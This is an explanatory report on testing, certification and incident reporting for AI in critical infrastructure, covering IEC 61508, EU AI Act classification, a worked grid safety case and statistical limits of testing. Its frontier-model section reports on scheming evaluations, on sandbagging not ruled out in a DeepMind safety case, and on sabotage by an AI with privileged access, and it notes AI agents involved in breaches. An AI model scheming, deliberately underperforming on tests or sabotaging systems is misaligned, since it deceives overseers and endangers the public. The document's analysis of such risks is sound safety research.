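# Assurance regimes for safety-critical AI: voluntary and mandatory testing and incident reporting

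## What an assurance regime is and where AI is used in critical infrastructure

An assurance regime is the set of rules and organisations for arguing that a system is safe enough to use, checking that argument, approving or rejecting the system, and revising that decision in light of experience. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have had such regimes for decades. AI has only parts of one. Companies test their models, some governments require reports of certain failures, and a few laws specify who must assess what. The gaps matter most where AI runs, or can access, essential services.

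Safety engineers distinguish hazards from risks. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as the chlorine store at a water treatment works. Risk also accounts for how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines risk as a "composite measure" of likelihood and severity. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight US and foreign partner agencies, repeats that definition. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A dosing fault that occurs once in 10,000 years and sickens 50,000 people then has the same expected toll, five people a year, as a fault that occurs every year and sickens five. Regulators seldom treat those two faults alike, and many set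 separate limits for the worst outcomes.

A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* summarises the American definition of critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would significantly affect national security, economic stability, public health or safety. Private companies make up 80 percent of the owners and operators. The two categories only partly overlap. A water company's billing software is part of critical infrastructure but is not safety-critical, and the reverse is true of a private car's brakes.

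*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), contrasts a bank, where a failed model might send a customer a needless fraud alert, with a utility, where a failed control system might cut off power or water. The comparison somewhat understates the risk at banks, since a fault in payment clearing would do far more harm than a stray alert. Still, it shows why an error rate means little until someone has worked out what an error would do.

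### Two kinds of AI

Much of the AI now used in infrastructure consists of components trained for one task. HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem* describes how utilities use them to forecast energy demand and transport networks use them to route traffic. Other examples are the part of a driverless car that detects pedestrians and software that marks suspicious areas on a medical scan. Each component takes a known type of input and returns a known type of output, so a tester can usually determine the correct output.

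CISA maps these uses onto the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial site into levels. Level 0 contains sensors and valves, level 1 the controllers that regulate them, level 2 the operators' supervisory screens, and level 3 site-wide systems. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. Task-specific predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, which engineers call operational technology because the equipment there acts on the physical world. Some newer controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or help hold a process in a known safe state.

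A large language model is a general-purpose model that takes instructions in ordinary language and can attempt almost any task described in words. An agent is software that uses such a model to take actions, such as running commands, logging in to accounts and changing files. CISA places language models mainly at levels 4 and 5, often working on data exported from the plant. It advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can fabricate plausible but false answers.

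That map dates from December 2025, and operators and their advisers have adopted or considered further uses since. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST plan for guidance to operators, lists agents that respond autonomously to cyberattacks among the systems that infrastructure may come to use. OpenMined describes operators adopting decision-support tools built from several agents. US Energy Department officials use AI to find weak points in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually in these sectors, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong. They also point out that AI itself depends on infrastructure,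 including data centres, power, water and telecommunications.

A general-purpose AI agent can also harm a plant that does not use it. Industrial control systems were once partly protected because few people had the expertise to attack them. Security specialists told Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that powerful models are removing that barrier, though the same models help defenders. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, goes further and reports that attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers. The coalition represents companies that sell protection for such systems, so its claims should be discounted somewhat, but both accounts suggest that AI is making attacks easier. AI agents were also involved in the 2026 breaches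 at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and at Medicare, the US public health insurance programme.

An operator that installs a forecasting model knows what the model has to do and can test it against the plant's operational profile, meaning the mix of situations it will meet and how often each occurs. When an agent intrudes from outside, the operator has not tested it and its developer knows nothing about the plant. CISA distinguishes safety, meaning physical safety, from security, meaning the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An intruding agent involves both, because it gets in through a security weakness and can cause a safety failure even while every AI component inside the plant works as designed.

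The EU AI Act applies its heavier duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into that class. The first covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU product law already requires an outside assessment. The second is a list of uses, which includes safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

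A demand forecaster may well fall outside the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, ties a "safety function" to the purpose the provider intends, and excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. The law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft guidelines in a similar way, saying that infrastructure AI counts if it directly protects physical integrity, but not if it only informs or optimises, or serves only cybersecurity. The amended definition, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, also covers components whose failure endangers people or property, whatever their purpose. A bad forecast can contribute to a blackout, but how far this second branch reaches is unsettled, and the draft guidelines came out seven weeks before the amendment. A general-purpose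 model whose provider intends no safety function is even harder to bring under the definition, and the Act covers such models under separate rules.

### The five parts of a regime

An airliner passes through every part of a mature regime, and the order is much the same for other products.

An assurance regime begins with a safety claim. For example, aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require that any failure that would destroy an aircraft be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean about one chance in a billion per hour of flight. The claim specifies an outcome, a rate, and the conditions of use under which it holds. Other industries use the term "safety case" for a single structured document that sets out a maker's whole argument from claim to evidence.

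The manufacturer then gathers evidence by analysing how parts can fail and in what combinations, bending a wing well past the highest load expected in service, and flying test aircraft for hundreds of hours. No flight test is long enough to observe a one-in-a-billion event, so the manufacturer infers the figure from the failure rates of parts and the independence of backups.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in Europe review this material as assessors. Their independence is a matter of degree. The FAA, for example, has long delegated much of the detailed checking to employees of the manufacturer whom it authorises to act on its behalf.

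Permitting an aircraft's use takes several decisions. The regulator certifies the design, then each aircraft built to it. The airline also needs its own certificate before it may carry passengers, even if its aircraft are certified.

The last element is feedback from use. Crews, mechanics and airlines report faults and close calls, and the regulator can order repairs or withdraw its permission. In 2019, authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people. The assessor had accepted the safety claim and the evidence for it, and only experience in service exposed the error. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that even perfectly designed AI safety policies will not prevent every serious harm, so someone has to collect reports of what happens in practice.

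The arrangements for AI in a plant look thin by comparison. To illustrate a business case rather than a full safety argument, CISA gives an invented example of an operator deciding whether to let AI predict failures in an industrial generator. The business targets are 30 days' warning, 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and a 10 percent improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. The only risk mentioned is replacing equipment too early. There is no figure for failures the system may miss, which would be the main hazard at a hospital or a pumping station.

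Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA recommends more demanding evidence. Operators should test the system first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic rigs with real hardware connected, and only then in production. They should also log its decisions and set thresholds at which the plant falls back on non-AI controls. But the operator both assesses the system and gives permission to use it. CISA acknowledges that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required at industrial sites.

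### From voluntary to mandatory

Most arrangements for AI fall somewhere between voluntary and mandatory. The least binding are a company's private practices, which it adopts for its own reasons and can stop without telling anyone. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) notes that leading AI companies already run adversarial tests and monitoring as part of ordinary development. If a company publicly promises to continue, stopping becomes harder, because outsiders can compare what it does with what it promised.

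A promise becomes enforceable when a law penalises the company for breaking it. California's SB 53 regulates frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) and penalises the large ones for breaking the safety frameworks they write for themselves. Each company still chooses much of its framework's content, but it can no longer quietly drop its commitments.

A law can set a requirement and leave the detail to a technical standard. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law once the standard has been cited in the Official Journal. A company that takes another approach has to show that it is good enough. This arrangement works poorly when the standards are late. The Parliament and Council gave that delay as one reason why compliance had proved more burdensome than expected, and they postponed the high-risk duties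 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Until those duties apply, they may change less in practice than voluntary commitments that companies already keep.

The strictest assurance regimes require a licence, so a product such as an airliner cannot be used until it is approved. *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches a comparable approval scheme for frontier AI.

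Private pressure can make a voluntary arrangement more binding without any new law. CISA's guidance describes every action taken under it as voluntary, but it urges operators to demand contract terms from their suppliers, including the right to switch AI features off, and those terms are binding once the contract is signed. Certification by an outside body works similarly. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues for independent certification that continues after release, but concedes that it will matter only if commercial decisions come to reflect it.

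Testing can be voluntary where incident reporting is mandatory. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore compares countries separately on legally required assessment before use, voluntary certification schemes and supervision after deployment. For example, a German electricity company must report significant cyber incidents under the EU's NIS2 Directive, which *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) describes as widening incident-reporting obligations across critical sectors. But the CISA guidance that Germany's own cybersecurity agency co-signed only advises the company on how to test an AI system before connecting it to the plant. Reporting can also be both mandatory and voluntary within one regime. EU aviation law combines compulsory reports with a voluntary channel and protects people who use either, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends as a model for AI.

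### Who has to act

The main candidates for a duty to test or report are the developer, who builds the AI system; the operator, who uses it; and the victim, who suffers the harm and may never have chosen to deal with the AI. EU law calls the first two the "provider", which places a system on the market or into service under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it.

Laws differ in whom they place duties on. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, and SB 53 requires frontier developers to report (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Infrastructure law places duties on operators instead. In Australia, for instance, the entities responsible for critical assets must maintain a risk management programme that covers cyber threats, suppliers, staff and physical hazards. AI law rarely places a duty on victims, though some researchers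 want to help members of the public report incidents voluntarily. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how people without technical knowledge would do this.

People outside the developer often notice problems that its monitoring tools do not detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The definition of an incident is disputed. Broadly, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, while a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Act's reporting duty covers only harm that has occurred, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public archive, also accepts near misses.

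When AI is a component inside a plant, a contract can require the parties to share information. CISA advises vendors to tell their customers if they find that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. No such contract exists when an agent built by one company and run by a second party breaks into a utility. The developer may hold records of what the agent did without knowing that they matter. Whoever ran the agent knows its instructions and may have good reason not to disclose them. The utility sees the damage and, if it is subject to a law like NIS2, must report a cyber incident, but it may never learn that AI was involved.

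## What a certifier would need to be shown

### How conventional assurance works

Conventional safety assurance identifies what could go wrong, then gathers evidence that it is unlikely enough. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), sets the basic rules for electronic control equipment, including emergency shut-down systems, railway signals and turbine controls.

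In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) uses the example of a pressure vessel that could burst. Engineers first list the harmful events the vessel could cause and trace each back to its causes, which is called a hazard analysis. They then decide how often they can tolerate each event and compare that with how often it would happen without protection. The ratio is the risk reduction that the protective equipment has to supply. In IEC's example, a safety function makes an accident 80 times rarer, so it happens about once every 800 years instead of every ten, but it would still kill one person each time.

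The engineers now have a requirement that states what the equipment must do, such as open a valve within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and how dependably it must do so, which in IEC's example is a risk reduction of 150. They trace the requirement through the design to a particular sensor, controller and valve, and then to tests of the valve opening on time. Each requirement should lead to a test, and each part of the design should lead back to a requirement, so that unexplained features stand out. Someone who did not design the equipment then checks the work. A colleague can do this for the least demanding functions, but the most demanding need a separate organisation.

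IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that run continuously or are needed often, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the ranges below, and the last column converts them into years of continuous running.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
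| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that nobody may claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ for such systems, however good the design. For a valve that acts only in emergencies, engineers use the probability that it fails when needed. If the valve must reduce risk by a factor of 150, it may fail in one of 150 emergencies, which is safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

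Failure rates suit parts that wear out, but software fails because someone made a mistake in the specification or the code, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. IEC calls these systematic failures and says they are the reason SILs exist. For software, a SIL mostly sets how rigorously engineers must specify, write and test it. "SIL 3 software" therefore means software developed by methods that the standard's committee judged good enough, not software whose failure rate has been measured over thousands of years of operation.

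The IEC's overview also cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems. Specification errors were the main cause of 44 percent, and changes made after commissioning were the main cause of another 20 percent. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, but specification and changes after commissioning are also two of the areas where machine learning causes the most trouble.

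Individual industries have built on this method. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is exposed to it and whether the driver could control it, then use the combination to assign one of four automotive levels, A to D. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) notes that the standard also requires a safety case. DO-178C, for aircraft software, is more specific about testing. If a software failure could be catastrophic, testers must run every statement in the code and show that each condition in each decision can change the result by itself.

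ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a driverless car can kill someone when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a working camera may fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448 covers such cases and requires developers to search for the conditions that trigger them. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles with no human driver, adds a safety case for the whole product and measurements in service that show when an assumption in the safety case is no longer true.

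### What a learned component breaks

Much of the method still applies when a component has learned its behaviour from data. A chlorine leak is the same hazard, with the same tolerable rate, whatever controls the valve. But engineers have difficulty tracing the requirement into the design and verifying the result.

The first problem is that a trained network lacks a detailed specification. Developers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian. "Detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" is a good requirement, but it does not break down into smaller ones that a programmer could implement and a tester could check. Developers use training examples in place of those smaller requirements, and the examples are incomplete.

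Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. The network runs much the same multiplications on every input, so one photograph may exercise nearly every line of its code. A tester could reach 100 percent coverage with little testing and still know almost nothing about how the network will handle the next photograph. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights, and engineers have no agreed measure of when they have tested those enough.

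A certifier would need to examine the training data as closely as the design. CISA warns that industrial operators find it particularly hard to capture safety-related edge cases, because a well-run plant seldom produces them. Ten uneventful years of data from a substation, for example, would give a model very few such cases to learn from.

Updates are the other problem, because retraining can change every weight at once. A model may improve on average and get worse in a situation it used to handle. When a programmer changes one function in ordinary software, engineers can work out what else depends on it and repeat the tests for those parts. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate as the plant around it changes, which engineers call drift.

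### How standards bodies and regulators have responded

Standards bodies and regulators have responded mainly by asking for evidence about data and by limiting what a learned component may do. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements specific to datasets and an argument that the finished model meets its own requirements. A PAS is a provisional document that ISO issues when an industry cannot wait for a full standard.

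For other industries, ISO and IEC published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can apply existing functional-safety standards to them as they are, with additional measures, or not at all. The report contains no requirements, and the two bodies then began drafting a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has gone furthest in developing a substitute for line-by-line tracing. Under its approach, called learning assurance, the developer provides evidence of how it chose the data, trained the model and established that the model works on cases outside the training data, all within stated operating conditions. The agency's 2024 guidance covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal. The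 US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in July 2024 that distinguishes AI that finishes learning before approval from AI that keeps learning in service. A strong reason to freeze a model before approval is that regulators can then assess it much as they assess any fixed design.

In a joint paper issued in September 2024, nuclear regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States advised developers to consider how bad the consequences of an AI failure would be and how much autonomy the system has, and to keep applying established nuclear safety principles. The paper did not create a separate approval route for AI.

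In a NIST concept note dated 7 April 2026, Sheh and Stanley promise guidance for all infrastructure sectors. It will address the need for deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation, fail-safe operation, resistance to deliberate attack and rigorous testing. One of their examples is a plant monitor that watches for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it. They set no requirements yet, but ask operators and suppliers for use cases, sources of confusion and gaps in existing guidance. Some of the listed properties are easier to achieve than they sound. For example, a frozen network can be deterministic, giving the same answer to the same input every time, even when that answer is wrong.

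### A safety case for a control room

If no standard can set out fixed steps for certifying a learned component, the developer has to argue in a safety case that the component is safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the practice spread after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

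A safety case contains claims, evidence and an argument. Claims are statements that can be true or false, such as "the pump is adequately safe for routine use". Evidence is test results, analyses and records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and is the part people most often leave out. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through the example of an insulin pump. It first defines every term in the top claim, using the treatment guidelines to define "routine use" and taking "adequately safe" to mean that each hazard is reduced as low as reasonably practicable. It then divides the claim into one subclaim per hazard: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection.

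The same method works for a hypothetical but realistic AI system. An electricity company wants AI to recommend which circuit breakers to open and close, and in what order, so that crews can work on a line while customers keep their supply. An engineer reads each plan and carries it out. Even with the engineer involved, the system falls under IEC 61508, which covers decision-support tools whose errors affect safety.

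The top claim might read, "Version 3 of the switching adviser is acceptably safe for recommending planned switching on the northern network, within its operating limits." Those limits would exclude storms and other emergencies, require network data less than ten seconds old, and prevent the adviser from operating a breaker itself. The adviser would be a model trained for this one task, since CISA advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

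| Hazard | Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A plan energises a line that people are working on | No plan reaches the engineer if it conflicts with a current work permit | Tests of a simple, conventional program that compares each plan with the permit register; records of crews testing lines for voltage |
| A plan overloads other lines and starts a wider blackout | After every step, the network could lose one more line without overload | A separate power-flow simulation of each plan; trials on rare network layouts |
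| A plan cuts off a hospital or waterworks | No plan disconnects an essential customer without confirmed backup | An audit of the customer register; tests using past outages |
| Engineers can no longer plan switching without the AI | Staff can do the same work safely by hand | Timed drills with the adviser turned off |

By design, most of this evidence concerns ordinary equipment and people, and very little depends on understanding how the model works internally. The permit check is a short program with a complete specification, so engineers can verify it with conventional methods, and it protects the crew whatever the AI recommends.

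How reliable the model itself must be depends partly on the checks applied to its plans. Suppose it produces 10,000 plans a year, and the company will tolerate one overload from a bad plan every 1,000 years. If engineers catch nine out of ten bad plans, and the simulation catches 99 out of 100 of those they miss, one bad plan in 1,000 gets past both. The model can then produce about one bad plan a year, or one in 10,000, without exceeding that limit. The number of trials needed to demonstrate that rate is a separate problem.

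If the data goes stale, the simulation contradicts the plan or the network moves outside the approved limits, the adviser withdraws its plan and alerts the engineer, who works from the written switching procedures. That fallback is safe for planned maintenance because the work can wait. The main reason for excluding emergencies is that the fallback would be much less safe during a fault, when doing nothing can make matters worse. CISA wants operators to add the steps for bypassing an AI system to their existing safety and incident-response procedures, and to maintain the manual skills that the fallback requires.

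The weakest assumption is that the checks are independent. The AI, the simulation and the engineer's screen probably all take the position of each breaker from the same database. If the database shows a closed breaker as open, all three can be wrong together. If that error caused most of the bad plans, nearly all of those plans would pass, and an overload would be expected almost once a year instead of once in 1,000 years. The crew's voltage test would still protect the crew, but not the rest of the network.

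Hawkins distinguishes two kinds of challenge to a safety case, and both apply here. A bad plan that got through last year would rebut the claim directly. The shared database undercuts the claim, because the plans may all be good but the simulation is no longer a good reason to think so. The remedy is to compare recorded breaker positions with something measured separately, such as the current in each line. CISA similarly recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors.

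This safety case should also cover several other things CISA asks for. Data should flow from the control network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. Logs should identify the AI separately from human users. Operators should know how many false alarms to expect for each real problem. If the simulation wrongly flags 2 percent of sound plans, the control room gets about 200 false alarms a year for each true one, and engineers may stop reading the alarms carefully. The figure of nine in ten would then be hard to defend.

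### Safety cases for frontier models

Unlike the switching adviser, a frontier model has no single task and no known network around it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) keeps the basic safety case format and gives it four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The scope can be as wide as release to the general public, and the starting presumption is that the system is unsafe.

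Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sorted the available safety arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models improve. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how strong these arguments are. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have nonetheless included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

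Few people have proposed a tolerable failure rate. *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* suggests that a company might have to keep the total existential risk it causes over its lifetime below 0.25 percent. Engineers could not derive such a figure from the failure rates of parts, as they would for a valve. Feakins and colleagues give one of the few measured examples of risk reduction. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, cut a measure of scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A tenfold reduction only reaches the threshold of SIL 1 on IEC's scale, and the result was measured in tests rather than in use.

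For example, Google DeepMind argues that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model cannot cause severe harm by scheming, because a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes what six outside reviewers found after spending about four person-months on the safety case. The case did not define severe harm. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with roughly 185,000 employees. The tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on the tasks tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. Nothing in the case ruled out sandbagging, in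 which a model deliberately underperforms.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both happened without concealment, through access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary checks. The CrowdStrike example is strong, but Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe harm, so it supports their point only by analogy. Both were also accidents, whereas the safety case concerns deliberate sabotage, but an AI with similar access would still not need to hide for long to cause severe harm.

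Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the document to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. They held the document to the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was research. They also credit the company with publishing the reasoning and tests that made their review possible.

Feakins and colleagues object more fundamentally that frontier proposals mostly begin with a finished model and argue from the dangerous things it failed to do in tests. In aviation and nuclear power, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They note that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that a bird strike test confirms only part of that. If AI developers use the term "safety case" without following the practice, the record of safety cases in other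 industries is no reason to trust theirs. This is persuasive up to a point, but engineers understand the physics that makes a carefully designed engine safer, whereas nobody yet understands training well enough to predict a model's behaviour from how it was trained. Evidence about development would help most in revealing the organisation's own failings, such as rushed reviews or ignored warnings.

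### Can a safety case justify a decision already made?

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees. The aircraft had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, described its faults in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the manufacturers, and the engineers and crews who worked with the aircraft had no part in it. When the ministry accepted it, 40 percent of the risks had still not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. According to the inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation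 of deviance*, those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is confirmation bias. People asked to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and reviewers who follow their argument tend to do the same. Hobbs says it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias. An AI company that has spent heavily on a model is also eager to release it, which gives it a further incentive to conclude that the model is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) therefore treats writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning.

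Leveson prefers rules that prescribe what developers must do. In *NYTimes*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Leveson (2014) argues that following a set process leaves no room for choosing favourable evidence. That is largely right, so the permit check in the control room should follow a fixed rule. But people usually write such rules from past accidents, and there are few accidents involving frontier models to learn from.

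Defenders of safety cases reply that a capable regulator is supposed to attack the cases. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, says that Britain and Australia rely on this for offshore oil, and finds no support for Leveson's statement that industries using safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson is not a neutral source, having helped to develop the British offshore regime, but Leveson gave no source for the statement. The defenders' reply holds only where the reviewer has some power. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact with Google DeepMind, they might have rejected its case early and asked for the missing analysis. As outsiders, they could only publish their criticisms.

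Another reply is to look for objections while writing the argument. Hawkins has authors stop after each layer of the argument to look for reasons it might be false, before they put work into the next. Barrett and colleagues wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that the evidence did not justify deployment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that decision-makers imagine that the system has caused a disaster and trace it back to their own mistakes. In its worked example, however, an independent peer judges only one of the seven exercises. The project team or the person concerned judges the other six, so much of the bias remains.

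Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them short, writing them in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The Ministry of Defence later rejected the new name, according to Feakins and colleagues.

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* revives something close to that idea for AI. Companies would publish the evidence for and against danger, including incidents and broken commitments, and outside experts would review it. The company would not have to conclude that its model is safe. The obvious drawback is that this relaxes the burden of proof, because a company that finds no compelling evidence of danger may go ahead even if it has not looked very hard. Redwood Research accepts that the burden belongs with developers but expects them to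 write bad safety cases and release their models anyway. Its proposed risk report would include a safety case for reviewers to criticise.

Hardly anyone has measured which approach prevents more accidents. *Safety Cases* (2020), by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, researchers at York, a centre of work on the method, describes the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor. It adds that the same is true of most safety activities, since major accidents are rare and no company will develop the same system twice to compare the results. A study that Wilkinson cites found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before they prepared a safety case.

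## How much testing would be enough

In the control-room example, the switching adviser is allowed to produce at most one bad plan in 10,000. The electricity company would need about 30,000 trials in a row without a bad plan to show by testing alone that the adviser meets this limit.

Suppose each plan has probability p of being bad. The adviser gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An adviser slightly worse than the limit could still pass by luck, so the tester makes n large enough that a lucky pass is rare. For a confidence level C, the chance of a lucky pass must be no more than 1 − C. Solving for n gives:

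n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95 percent confidence, the numerator is about −3. When p is small, the denominator is very close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. If p is 1 in 10,000, the exact number of trials is 29,956 at 95 percent confidence, and about 46,000 at 99 percent.

A 95 percent confidence level means that an adviser exactly at the limit would pass only one time in 20. The chance that an adviser that passes is good enough is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on what the company knew beforehand. An adviser that produces bad plans at a tenth of the permitted rate would still produce at least one in 30,000 trials, and so fail, about a quarter of the time. A tester can decide in advance to allow one bad plan, but then needs about 47,000 trials, or about 63,000 to allow two.

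At the adviser's usual workload, 30,000 live trials would take three years. The company could test faster by running old switching requests through the software, but an engineer would still have to judge whether each plan is good, which would take 10,000 hours at 20 minutes a plan.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

For a system that runs continuously, the same formula gives hours instead of trials. Showing that a system meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would take 340 years.

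In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. With one copy on test, the first failure would take 1.1 million years to appear on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such equipment. They also considered whether developers could fix bugs as they found them, plot the improvement in reliability and extrapolate. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

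Systems that make few decisions need less testing time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing for the same target, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so this does not shorten its testing. The switching adviser handles about 27 requests a day and has a far looser target.

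Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the dependability people require of critical software is often near or beyond what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the one-in-a-billion requirement had prompted the 1993 paper.

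More modest claims are still possible. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to make quantification an explicit objective, and a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The company could reasonably test a claim of one bad plan in 10,000.

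### How many miles for a driverless car

Road deaths are rare per mile, so driverless cars face a milder version of the aviation problem. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013.

| What the test should show, at 95 percent confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
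|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20 percent lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million |

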